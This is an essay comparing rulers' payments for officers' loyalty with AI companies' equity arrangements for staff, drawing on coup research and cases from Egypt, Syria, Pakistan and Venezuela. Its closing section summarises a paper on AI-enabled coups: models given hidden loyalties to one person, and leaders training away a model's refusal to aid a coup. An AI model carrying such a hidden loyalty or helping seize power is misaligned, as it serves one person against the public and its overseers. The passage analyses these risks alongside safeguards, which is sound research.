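|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | $200,000 | $90 million |
| 100 | 50% | $333,000 | $83 million |
| 50 | 100% | $2 million | Nothing |

Officers who are easy to replace cost less to keep loyal, because they have more to fear from a change of ruler. A ruler therefore has reason to promote officers who have few prospects without him and to keep many candidates ready to replace them. He also has reason to distrust an officer with rare skills, whom any other ruler would want.

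The example assumes that the challenger picks his later supporters without regard to what they did for him. If the plotters are old friends or brothers, this understates their chance of being kept on. The example also leaves out ethnic and religious ties. An officer from the ruler's own minority may expect to lose his place, and perhaps his life, whoever takes over. Because his chance of a place under a new ruler is close to zero, the current ruler can keep him loyal for even less pay than an officer in the table's pool of 500.

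### An army strong enough to defend the ruler

An army strong enough to defend the state is also strong enough to seize it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In the traditional view, a ruler facing a dangerous enemy must build up his army and accept a greater risk of a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that this reasoning is flawed, because plotters must overthrow the government and then defeat the enemy it was fighting. A stronger enemy makes the second task harder and the coup less attractive.

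A rough version of their argument changes the first formula slightly. Let s be the chance that the state survives if the army stays loyal, and c the chance that it survives after a coup, which is lower because the officers have been fighting each other. Pay and plunder are worth something only if the state survives, so the officer stays loyal if

sw ≥ pcV.

Suppose the colonel again has a 20% chance of winning a $2 million prize, and ignoring punishment, his loyalty has a price that depends on the enemy. Against a weak enemy, s might be 95% and c 90%, and keeping him loyal costs about $379,000. Against a strong one, s might be 60% and c 30%, and the cost falls to $200,000. This drop depends on a coup doing real damage to the country's defences. If c fell in exact proportion to s, the threat would not change his price.

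When the threat is moderate, a ruler may still want to limit what his army can do. Officers who expect such limits have a reason to misreport the danger they face. Because the ruler knows this, he may disbelieve them even when they tell the truth, and so leave himself short of troops.

An officer can also desert a ruler without plotting against him. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine gives the army a choice between staging a coup and declining to fight when rebels or crowds try to overthrow the ruler. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to save the old one. A ruler who pays officers enough to prevent a coup may therefore still pay them too little to make them risk their lives defending him.

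### Posts after retirement in Egypt

After 1991, President Hosni Mubarak drew Egypt's senior officers into his network of favours by promising them a reward when they retired. Yezid Sayigh calls it "a loyalty allowance" in a 2012 paper for the Carnegie Middle East Center. In return, the officers had to stay out of politics and accept fairly poor wages while they served. For the great majority, the allowance was a second career in the state sector, with a salary on top of their military pension. Each post came with its own bonuses and allowances.

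The delay gave the promise much of its force, as it does with deferred pay at civilian firms. Suppose a brigadier expects a post worth $10,000 a year for ten years after he retires at 52. At 51 he still has the whole $100,000 to lose, and one careless remark could lose it. The president and his chosen officials could leave an officer off the next list without explanation. They could also end an appointment later, so retired officers still had reason to be careful.

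Serving officers could see their former commanders in these jobs, which made the promise believable. Sayigh writes that officers became so common in civilian life that Egyptians, including the officers themselves, came to see their presence as natural.

Mubarak got two decades without a coup, but in February 2011, after 18 days of mass protest, the high command declined to crush the crowds and took power when he resigned. His officers could reasonably expect that the next government would still need them and have posts to give, so the allowance tied them to the state more than to Mubarak. Other explanations also fit. Many officers disliked the prospect of his son Gamal succeeding him, and the generals may have doubted that conscripts would fire on civilians.

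Two years later the army removed an elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and its commander, Abdel-Fattah el-Sisi, went on to become president. Sayigh's *The Second Republic* (2025) describes Sisi as holding "hyperpresidential" powers within a military guardianship that protects his regime but can't solve the country's political, economic and social problems.

### Flats for officers in Syria

Bashar al-Assad's army held together better than many people expected after war broke out in Syria in 2011. Tens of thousands of soldiers defected, but Khaddour (2015) observed in *Assad's Officer Ghetto* that after nearly four years of fighting, no major fighting unit had defected as a whole. A defection on that scale would have required middle- or high-ranking officers, and few of them had left.

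He attributes much of Syrian officers' cohesion to military housing around Damascus, above all in a suburb called Dahiet al-Assad. Officers, often from poor villages, could get a flat near the capital that they could never have bought on their salaries. The flat was usually the family's most valuable possession. Their neighbours were other officers, whose children went to the same schools, so the housing also separated them from the rest of Syrian society.

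The state had allocated the flats, and an officer who defected could expect to lose his. His wife and children also lived among his colleagues, so he would have to move them out unnoticed before he left. The housing therefore gave the regime leverage over the whole family. It mainly kept the officers who could have taken a brigade with them, while many conscripts, who had no such flats, deserted.

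Religion is a rival explanation. Many senior officers were Alawites, members of the same minority as Assad, and feared revenge if he fell. An Alawite colonel in a military flat had both reasons to stay, so we can't tell from his behaviour which mattered more. Comparing defection rates between Sunni officers of the same rank who lived in military housing and those who lived elsewhere would help, but no such comparison seems to exist.

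Officers also lived off bribes and favours. In another paper for the Carnegie Middle East Center (2016), Khaddour argues that decades of corruption had ruined the army as a fighting force before 2011, but then helped it survive the first five years of war.

### Land and business in Pakistan and Venezuela

Pakistan's officers receive urban plots and farmland on terms that improve with rank, and foundations run by the armed forces own businesses that make fertiliser, cement and much else. Ayesha Siddiqa described the system in her 2007 book *Military Inc.* Army headquarters controls most of these rewards, and a civilian prime minister has little say over who gets them.

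In the formula, w includes only what an officer would lose by plotting. If he keeps his land whether or not he joins a coup ordered by his own chief, the land does nothing to protect the prime minister, though it does give him a strong reason to obey the chief. Pakistan's army took power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, and each time the officer corps largely followed its commander. The business income may still make coups a little less tempting, since an army that already has what it wants gains less by governing. It may equally make officers quicker to act against a government that threatens their income.

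In Venezuela, by contrast, President Nicolás Maduro himself chose which officers ran parts of the economy. In 2016, during severe shortages, he put his defence minister in charge of the food supply, and in 2017 he made a general, Manuel Quevedo, head of the state oil company. He could move either man to another job. Such posts also offered chances for illegal income, which gave their holders another reason to stay loyal to Maduro, because a new government might put them on trial.

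The Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó tried to remove the fear of prosecution in 2019 by offering an amnesty to soldiers who changed sides. Few senior officers accepted, and his attempt to start a military uprising that April failed within a day. An amnesty is a weak promise because the people who grant it may later repeal it. Officers also had reason to fear Maduro's counterintelligence service, which arrested and tortured suspected plotters, so their refusal doesn't prove that they stayed for the money.

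### Spending and coups across countries

Cross-country studies usually measure officers' pay by the military budget, because few governments publish what officers actually earn. Powell divided the budget by the number of soldiers. He used yearly data on 151 countries from the early 1960s to 2008 to model the chance of a coup attempt and then the chance that an attempt would succeed. He controlled for income, economic growth, regime type and the time since the last attempt.

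Countries that spent more per soldier had fewer coup attempts. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of spending lowered the predicted chance of an attempt in a given year from 3.3% to 1.9%, a fall of 43%. If each year's chance is independent, the risk over a decade falls from about 29% to 17%. Armies at the 80th percentile for tanks and armoured vehicles per soldier also attempted 31% fewer coups than those at the 20th.

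In these data, Powell found no clear sign that parallel forces discouraged coup attempts, but they made attempts more likely to fail. The success rate fell from 69% to 36% between the 20th and 80th percentiles of a measure that combines the number of rival forces with their size. His journal article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, used data to 2000 and concluded that both money and parallel forces deter coups. The result for money therefore appears in both analyses, while the result for parallel forces seems to depend on the sample or the measure.

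Spending per soldier is a loose measure of what officers receive, because it includes fuel, training and missiles, and a general may steal part of it before it reaches the captains. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) collected data on officers' salaries in the Middle East and North Africa and separated coups by elite officers from coups by lower-ranking combat officers. The two groups had different incentives and opportunities, and the best way to prevent a coup depended on which group was likely to attempt it.

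Powell found that poorer countries had more coup attempts, but income had no clear effect once he accounted for spending per soldier. He concludes that wealth matters because it lets governments pay their soldiers. Rich countries nearly always spend more per soldier, though, so a model can easily confuse the effect of income with the effect of spending.

### When fear of a coup changes the budget

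These comparisons could mislead because a ruler who fears a coup may change military spending in response. If such rulers spend more, large budgets will coincide with a high risk of coups, and payment will look less effective than it is. If they cut the army's budget instead, payment will look more effective than it is.

Collier and Hoeffler argue that a government slightly worried about a coup cuts military spending, because a larger army contains more potential plotters. When the danger is high, the government spends more, because officers can run a protection racket in which they demand a bigger budget and threaten to make a coup more likely if they don't get it.

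Suppose officers can raise the government's yearly risk of losing power by half. That adds half a percentage point if the risk starts at 1%, and five points if it starts at 10%. A government that values staying in power at $10 billion would pay up to about $50 million to avoid the smaller increase and $500 million to avoid the larger one. Officers who make this threat risk a purge, so they make it only where the likely payment is large enough.

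Collier and Hoeffler tested this on successful coups around the world, jointly estimating how coup risk and military spending affect each other. For a country with average characteristics, the yearly risk of a successful coup was 1.57%. Military spending fell as coup risk rose to about 9%, and increased with risk above that level. Few countries were above 9%, so the estimated turning point is based on a small part of the data.

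Collier and Hoeffler found that higher military spending had no significant effect on the risk of a coup in their worldwide data. In their African data, which cover 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that went no further, higher spending reduced successful coups but had a weaker effect on plots and failed attempts. The money may have satisfied the officers who could have won. *Coup Traps* (Collier and Hoeffler 2005), an earlier draft, had suggested that high spending might raise the risk, so the finding was not stable across their own work.

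To separate cause from effect, the 2006 paper relied partly on the military spending of neighbouring countries. A country probably spends more on its military when its neighbours do, and the method assumes that the neighbours' spending has no other effect on whether the country's officers plot a coup. McMahon and Slantchev give a reason to doubt this assumption, since a well-armed neighbour may make officers more loyal directly by making a coup more dangerous for the country. The African estimate could then overstate the effect of military spending on loyalty by including the effect of the foreign threat.

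When coups were likely, African governments may have spent more to build rival forces that could guard against the army, rather than to meet officers' demands. Collier and Hoeffler reject this explanation because most governments in the worldwide data cut spending when the risk rose. That argument is not decisive if governments in high-risk countries choose different defences from governments elsewhere.

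*Loyalty for sale* (Leon, 2014) found that coups were more likely where the military received a relatively low share of national income, even after allowing for the effect of successful coups on military spending. Leon estimated that effect by comparing spending after successful and failed coups, and found that successful coups raise spending. Whether a coup attempt succeeds depends partly on luck, such as whether the president is at home. The comparison assumes that success is otherwise unrelated to the existing trend in military spending. According to a colleague's summary for Econlib (2016), the data cover successful and failed coups in 153 countries from 1963 to 1999.

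Leon's method handles the effect of coups on later budgets better than Powell's does. However, it relies on luck playing a large part in whether a coup succeeds, and a well-funded, popular army may be more likely both to succeed and to get a larger budget afterward. Together, the studies make it likely that money prevents some coups, though their findings differ on where it works. Powell's 43% is best read as the difference in behavior between well-funded and poorly funded armies, because his model does not remove the influence of coup risk on spending.

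*The Myth of Coup-proofing* examined coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became rarer, and rulers who protected themselves well stayed in office longer, but their underlying risk of falling to a coup remained high throughout their rule.

### The collapse of Assad's army

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked government positions in north-western Syria. Within three days they took most of Aleppo, one of the country's two largest cities. On 4 December President Bashar al-Assad decreed a 50% pay rise for career soldiers. Hama fell the next day. Most of the army went home without a serious fight, and Assad fled to Russia on 8 December as the rebels entered Damascus.

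The raise failed, but it was a poor test of whether pay can buy loyalty. The collapse had begun a week earlier, and few soldiers can have received any extra money before it was over. The decree excluded conscripts, and the raise was small because inflation had reduced ordinary soldiers' pay to a few tens of dollars a month. A soldier earning $30 a month would have gained $15 a month, or $180 over a year. If he thought Assad had a 20% chance of lasting that long, the raise was worth $36 to him, while he faced a real chance of dying that week.

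The officers' flats are a better test, because they were worth far more and officers had held them for years. An officer with a $50,000 flat who thinks the regime has a 95% chance of surviving expects to lose about $47,500 by defecting. If he thinks it has a 10% chance, he expects to lose $5,000. He would be much better off if everyone fought and won, because he would keep the flat, but his own decision to fight hardly changes the regime's chance of surviving. So a benefit that only the ruler can protect may keep an army loyal for years and then stop working within days, once officers expect each other to leave.

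Assad's loss of foreign support is a rival explanation that has little to do with pay. Russia's air force had rescued him in 2015, when he was also losing ground, but by 2024 Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had supplied some of his best fighters, and had struck his Iranian backers. Officers had much the same housing in both years, but much less help came from abroad in 2024. This suggests that the housing had been enough to keep them loyal only while Russia and Iran made the regime likely to survive.

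Corruption may have mattered more than either. Some commanders took bribes to let soldiers stay at home, so units were smaller in the field than on paper. Years of war and poverty had exhausted the remaining men. On this account, no raise in December could have helped, because much of the army no longer existed. The rebels had also become better organised, and they promised safety to soldiers who laid down their arms. That made it less dangerous for soldiers to stand aside, the choice Paine's theory emphasises.

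These problems are hard to separate because each made the others worse. Poor pay encouraged commanders to sell leave, which emptied their units and made defeat more likely, and the prospect of defeat made both pay and property worth less. But Assad's officers did not overthrow him even in his last week, so the methods that Quinlivan described in Syria had served their purpose of preventing a coup.

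Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had a similar end. According to Powell's dissertation, his spending per soldier rose from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975, while the army more than doubled to 55,000 men. He divided it into rival units and let much of the money go to graft instead of training. No coup removed him in more than 30 years. When rebels backed by Rwanda marched across the country in 1996 and 1997, his army mostly fled or looted, and he lost power in about seven months.

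## Where the comparison between employees and officers holds and where it fails

A Syrian officer with a flat near Damascus and a researcher with $2 million of OpenAI units both had a lot to lose by turning on the people in charge. The argument that they were in the same position has three steps:

1. An officer's payoffs last only while the ruler survives and favours him, so he has a reason to keep the ruler in power.
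2. An employee's equity is worth money only while the company does well, and under OpenAI's old terms she also needed its leaders' agreement to keep it.
3. Equity therefore binds employees to those in charge, as payoffs bind officers.

### Whom the money depends on

The first step is true of some officers, such as the Syrians whose flats depended on Assad's survival as well as his favour. But Egypt's generals could expect posts from whoever ran the state after Mubarak, and Pakistan's officers get their land from army headquarters. Payoffs like these tie officers to the state or the army, so they protect a ruler only while he controls that institution.

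A share's value depends on the company, which can outlive its chief executive. If the board replaces him, employees still own the same shares, though perhaps at a lower price. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff feared for their equity units because they expected the company to lose most of its staff without Altman, not because any contract tied the units to him.

The leaders' discretion over equity is closer to a ruler's favour, but OpenAI's 2023 agreement gave that discretion to the company and its manager, not to a named person. During the November crisis, the directors trying to remove Altman formally controlled the manager. Discretion held this way helps a chief executive only while he and his allies control the company and its manager.

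The conclusion also needs a premise that the argument leaves out, which is that the employee can't replace what she would lose. Suppose she has a chance p of losing equity worth E if she speaks, another employer would make up R of the loss, and she values speaking at b. She keeps quiet if

p(E − R) > b.

An employee has $2 million of equity at stake, a 10% chance of losing it if she speaks, and a benefit from speaking (b) of $100,000. If nobody would compensate her for the loss, she keeps quiet, because her expected loss is $200,000. If a competitor would replace $1.5 million of the equity, her expected loss falls to $50,000 and she speaks. For most officers, the compensation available elsewhere (R) is close to zero, because few armies want an officer who has just betrayed his ruler.

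### The comparison line by line

| | Officers | OpenAI staff in early 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic staff in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is paid | Pay, posts, housing, land | Salary and profit participation units | Salary, shares, options and restricted stock units |
| Who can revoke it | The ruler or the army command | The company, partly on grounds it judged for itself | The company, for unvested equity; OpenAI has promised not to cancel vested units |
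| Whether it can be sold | Posts can't; land and housing sometimes can | Only in sales the company ran | On an exchange, in stages, at Anthropic; in company-run sales at OpenAI |
| Whether rivals bid for the person | Rarely, and accepting may be treason | Yes | Yes, with very large offers to a few |
| What loyalty is bought | Not plotting, and willingness to use force | Staying, then silence after leaving | Mainly staying |
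| Whether a higher law restrains the payer | Seldom, since the ruler often controls the courts | Yes, though no court ruled on the terms | Yes, with some new protection for safety staff |
| Whether the terms are public | Widely known but seldom written down | Written down but secret | Anthropic's sale restrictions are; OpenAI's are known mainly through the press |

OpenAI's position in early 2024 was much closer to a ruler's than either company's is now. Revocation, sale and publicity are among the points of comparison that have changed since then. In early 2024, outsiders who noticed that OpenAI's former staff were silent could not look up why. Anthropic had to disclose its rules on staff share sales in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, so outsiders can now look up how long a former employee must wait before selling.

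Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes the arrangement between Mubarak and his senior officers in Egypt as a "tacit bargain", which the officers all understood without needing to sign anything. Because an officer knew about the bargain in advance, it could influence his behaviour for his whole career. OpenAI, by contrast, had a signed document that few people outside the company knew existed.

### Egypt's allowance and OpenAI's units

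Egypt's loyalty allowance is the closest match to equity that depends on silence. Egypt asked officers to stay out of politics, AI developers asked employees not to criticize them, and in both cases the payer controlled a sum much larger than anything else the person was likely to receive.

*Above the State* (Sayigh, 2012) reports that a major general retired on a pension of up to 3,000 Egyptian pounds a month, then about $500. The civilian posts he might hope for reportedly paid between 100,000 and 1 million pounds a month, so even the lowest salary was about 33 times the maximum pension. Kokotajlo was similarly dependent on his units, which he estimated were at least 85% of his family's wealth, although his family could live on what remained.

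Both payers also kept some control over people after they retired or left. Egypt's senior officers received six-month contracts on retirement that kept them in uniform, and the armed forces could renew these for ten years or more. An officer therefore had to be in favour every six months to have the contract renewed. OpenAI's former staff had no fixed renewal date, but each tender offer gave the company a similar chance to reconsider whom to include.

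OpenAI's terms look worse in one respect, because the Egyptian officer got a new job in return for his restraint, whereas the departing employee only got to keep what she had already earned. The offer to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had no vested equity, was more like the Egyptian bargain because he would have gained close to $1 million by signing.

Another difference makes OpenAI's terms look milder than Egypt's system, which controlled officers while they served. According to former officers and officials whom Sayigh interviewed, junior officers whom their superiors thought political or untrustworthy never rose above major and had to retire by their early forties. Those who rose further put up with modest pay while waiting for their turn. OpenAI demanded silence when an employee left, so the demand could not have shaped her earlier behaviour unless she knew it was coming.

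### What the 2025 bidding shows

An officer who dislikes his ruler can rarely take his skills to a competing army, but an AI researcher in San Francisco can join a competing developer in the same city. The pay that developers offer researchers to switch became public in 2025.

That June, Meta was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" group. Altman said on a podcast that it had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses as high as $100 million and even larger yearly pay (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025)). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that $100 million was the total pay offered to some recruits, not a signing bonus, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Both men had reasons to distort the figure. A huge bonus made the people who refused it look loyal to OpenAI, and Meta would not have wanted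 every candidate to expect one.

Meta agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, $200 million over several years. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) puts the largest reported package at more than $300 million over four years.

Altman said that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted Meta's offers so far. Eight days later, reports appeared that the three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office were going to Meta (이, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo). News of four more departures came that weekend. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff it felt as though someone had broken into the company's home and stolen something. He said its leaders were talking day and night to people with offers and were reworking pay.

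OpenAI therefore responded to the threat of losing staff by offering them more. It planned a large sale of staff shares that summer. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) describes such sales as an important way for start-ups to keep talented people. A company can use its control over sales to frighten employees who have nowhere else to go, but it has to let employees sell when competitors keep trying to hire them.

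The bidding is weaker evidence about everyone else. A recruiter quoted by 이 estimated that only 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, could develop and deploy the large models on which other AI products are built. Recruiters profit from scarcity, so the true number may be higher, but most employees of AI companies are not in this group. A researcher with $10 million of vested equity and a $100 million offer could afford to lose the equity, but a policy analyst with $2 million of units and no such offer could not. People who study a company's conduct may also have more to criticise than those who train its models.

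Meta reportedly offered several Anthropic employees tens of millions of dollars each. Dario Amodei told staff that he would not start a bidding war for a few individuals, and many of them reportedly stayed anyway (Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*). Some probably stayed out of loyalty, but staying also turned out to be very profitable. According to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026), even people who had joined Anthropic in late 2025 had seen their stakes grow fivefold by August 2026. An employee who turned down $20 million in mid-2025 may have expected her Anthropic shares to be worth more.

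Competition between employers also protects some critics better than others. An employee who thinks OpenAI is careless can move to Anthropic or Google, where that opinion does her little harm. If she thinks all of these companies should slow down, she has fewer obvious places to go, because nearly everyone who wants her skills is building the same technology, and R may be much smaller for her than the headlines suggest.

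The bidding has nevertheless given top researchers more power over executives. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that these researchers have used their scarcity to challenge executives, and that their perks include favourable vesting schedules and wide freedom to post opinions online. One OpenAI investor said that to keep such people, chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation. The theory of coups in the previous section similarly predicts that an officer with rare skills is expensive to keep loyal, because any ruler would want such an officer.

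### Nobody is ordered to shoot

A ruler may need his officers to fire on a crowd, and he finds out whether they will only when he needs them to. If an officer thinks he might die or stand trial for it, persuading him takes much more than giving him a flat. An AI company needs its employees to keep working and, at worst, to keep quiet, and it can get both from someone who despises its leaders.

The punishments differ as much as the demands. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, they risked their jobs and their equity, and most of them already had offers of other jobs. Soldiers who refuse orders together commit mutiny, which some states punish with death. Fear of prison and death accounts for much of an army's obedience, so one can't use it to estimate how obedient equity alone would make employees.

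The difference in risk also helps explain why similar worries had opposite effects at OpenAI in 2023 and in Syria in 2024. In both cases, people feared that what they owned would soon be worth very little. OpenAI's staff demanded their leader's return, which only required each of them to sign a letter. Assad's soldiers could have saved the regime only by fighting, and most went home.

AI companies work with armed forces, but even there staff have been able to object. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the US defence department in 2026. An engineer who refuses to build a military system can also resign and work somewhere else, which a conscript can't.

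### Equity that nobody can take back

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical employee, has 2,600 vested shares that she can sell to anyone at any time, and no contract lets the company cancel them. If she sells them all and puts the money in a savings account, the company's leaders can no longer affect her wealth through those shares. If she keeps them, she still wants the company to do well, but so does any other shareholder.

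She would still care who runs the company under this arrangement. If the board dismissed a chief executive whom investors admired, the share price might fall 30% before she could sell any shares. She would lose $600,000 on a $2 million holding, and she might sign a letter asking for him back. If she had sold three-quarters of her shares the year before, she would lose $150,000. The freedom to sell therefore weakens her tie to a leader mainly if she sells before the crisis.

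A critic with inside knowledge of a serious hidden fault in a product generally could not sell her shares before publishing it, because trading on important information that the public lacks is illegal. She may therefore have to accept the fall in share price that her disclosure causes.

Anthropic's vested shares are coming close to this arrangement. According to Financial Express, holders could become free to sell as many as 1.6 billion shares within 76 days of the prospectus. Yet its staff will still have a good deal to lose by quitting or being fired. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, of which employees could already exercise about $50 billion. The remaining $48 billion averages roughly $9 million for each of the company's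 5,300 employees, though the distribution is certainly very uneven.

An officer's flat would likewise stop binding him to the ruler if he owned it outright, could sell it to anyone and could move his family out whenever he liked. He could even sell it and use the money to desert. An irrevocable payoff may earn a ruler some gratitude, and it may leave a rich officer with less reason to want a coup, but the ruler can't threaten to take it away.

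### A leader who chooses the sellers

Now suppose that nobody can cancel vested equity, but the chief executive alone decides who may sell it. He holds one sale a year and gives no reasons for excluding people. The company expects to go public in three years.

An employee holds $2 million of units, which make up 85% of her wealth, and would like to sell now. If she has to wait, the units have a 50% chance of doubling in value and a 50% chance of becoming worthless, so their expected value is still $2 million. If she is risk-neutral, being left off the list costs her nothing.

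She is more likely to be cautious. Using the same logarithmic measure as before, let W be her total wealth of $2.35 million. If she can't sell, she ends up with $353,000 or $4.35 million, and the gamble is worth as much to her as a certain

√(353,000 × 4,353,000) ≈ $1.24 million.

Exclusion therefore hurts her as much as losing $1.1 million, even though the chief executive has taken none of her units. It would hurt a colleague with the same units and $18 million elsewhere only as much as losing about $100,000.

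An employee most resembles an officer when the chief executive chooses who may sell shares, because her comfort then depends on his opinion of her. That dependence also gives her a reason to want him gone. A rival for his job could promise to let everybody sell, and the employees he had excluded would have good reason to support that rival. A chief executive can only dismiss angry employees, who can then talk to reporters, whereas a ruler can arrest angry officers.

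OpenAI's 2023 agreement came fairly close to this arrangement. Its manager chose the sellers, and OpenAI used the prospect of exclusion from sales to pressure at least one man who would not sign its exit papers. But the board could remove the chief executive, investors wanted stock to buy, and from June 2024 the company promised former staff the same sales limit as current staff. A chief executive could not safely rely on the arrangement, because a public listing would end it and his own investors want it to end.

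### Whether the ties drive out critics

Rulers who promote officers for loyalty can end up with bad armies. In 1989 Mubarak removed a defence minister whom many Egyptians thought more popular than Mubarak himself, and two years later he appointed one whom some officers called his "poodle". Sayigh cites a leaked American assessment from 2008 that the army's readiness had declined under that minister. He argues that drawing senior officers into Mubarak's system cut them off from Egyptian society and made them less capable of initiative. The decline may have had other causes, such as the army's decades with little fighting and its dependence on American money. The damage seems to have come more from choosing officers for their loyalty than from paying them.

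The main evidence that critics left OpenAI comes from Kokotajlo, who said in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of AGI and only about 16 remained (Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is a former employee's estimate for one group in one year, so it does not describe OpenAI's staff today. The company replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

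Kokotajlo suspected that many had left because they shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, but he said he couldn't speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks. People may also have left for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team in May, so some had lost the project they came for, and competitors wanted their skills. Todor Markov, one of those who left, was working for Anthropic by the following spring.

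OpenAI's exit terms made leaving more expensive, so they can't have pushed these people out. Some may have left that summer because the company had just dropped its threat to claw back their equity units.

Equity could still have affected who remained. Suppose a team of 30 has ten members who think the company is reckless. Eight of them decide no amount of money is worth staying for and leave, and six of the other 20 leave for unrelated reasons. Two of the remaining 16 are worried, so the worried share has fallen from a third to an eighth without anyone changing their mind or being told to keep quiet. An executive who asks the team for its opinion will get a more reassuring answer than a year earlier.

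Goldman also quotes Kokotajlo's warning that people's incentives help determine which views count as reasonable inside a company. He was not surprised that staff at AI companies conclude that humanity would benefit if their own company won the race. An employee paid in shares has an obvious incentive to believe this, but she may also have joined because she already believed it.

According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Amodei has a seemingly related fear that employees are coming to Anthropic for the wrong reasons. By Exame's figures, $100,000 of Anthropic stock granted in 2023 was worth about $23 million on paper three years later, before dilution. If the prospect of such gains mainly attracts people who want the money, a company could lose its internal critics through recruitment, without threatening anyone.

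So far, large equity stakes have not stopped employees of AI developers from speaking out. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns, Curi reports. They presumably had a lot of equity at stake, though competitors would also have been glad to hire them.

### When leaders need fewer people

Researchers have bargaining power because companies can't build models without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if that changed. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. The paper argues that advanced AI could do their work and so remove that check. The possible plotters it considers include leaders of AI companies as well as heads of state and military officers.

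The paper identifies three main dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which would keep serving that person after the government or the army had adopted it. A small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computers.

Automation would also reduce the number of researchers whose loyalty a chief executive needs. If he can spend $1 billion a year on keeping essential researchers on his side, he can pay 500 people $2 million each. If AI systems do most of the research and he needs only 20 people, he can pay them $50 million each. A secret project is also less likely to be exposed when fewer people know of it. If each of them has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99% with 500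 people and about 18% with 20.

Exame reports that some researchers are in a hurry to become financially secure because they expect AI to make their skills less scarce. If they are right, the competing offers that now protect critics will shrink for most people, and the comparison with replaceable officers will become more accurate.

The companies are trying to bring about this change. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. For now, that work depends on scarce people. Exame relays a report that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

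Anthropic has not needed fewer staff so far. Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to figures from its filing reported by IBTimes UK. That count covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how many people are essential to building a model, a group that could shrink even while the company hires thousands of others.

Company rules can also keep leaders dependent on their staff. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders, with employees' support, overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. On that reading, the founders would need that support no matter how much of the research AI systems did, so they would have a reason to want employees who felt loyal to them.

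Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several groups. The first proposal would let a model refuse an unlawful order, as a soldier can. But a leader who wanted the model to be loyal to him would try to have that refusal removed in training. The employees most likely to notice would be the few still working on its training, so their silence would matter far more to him than that of the hundreds who signed OpenAI's exit papers.
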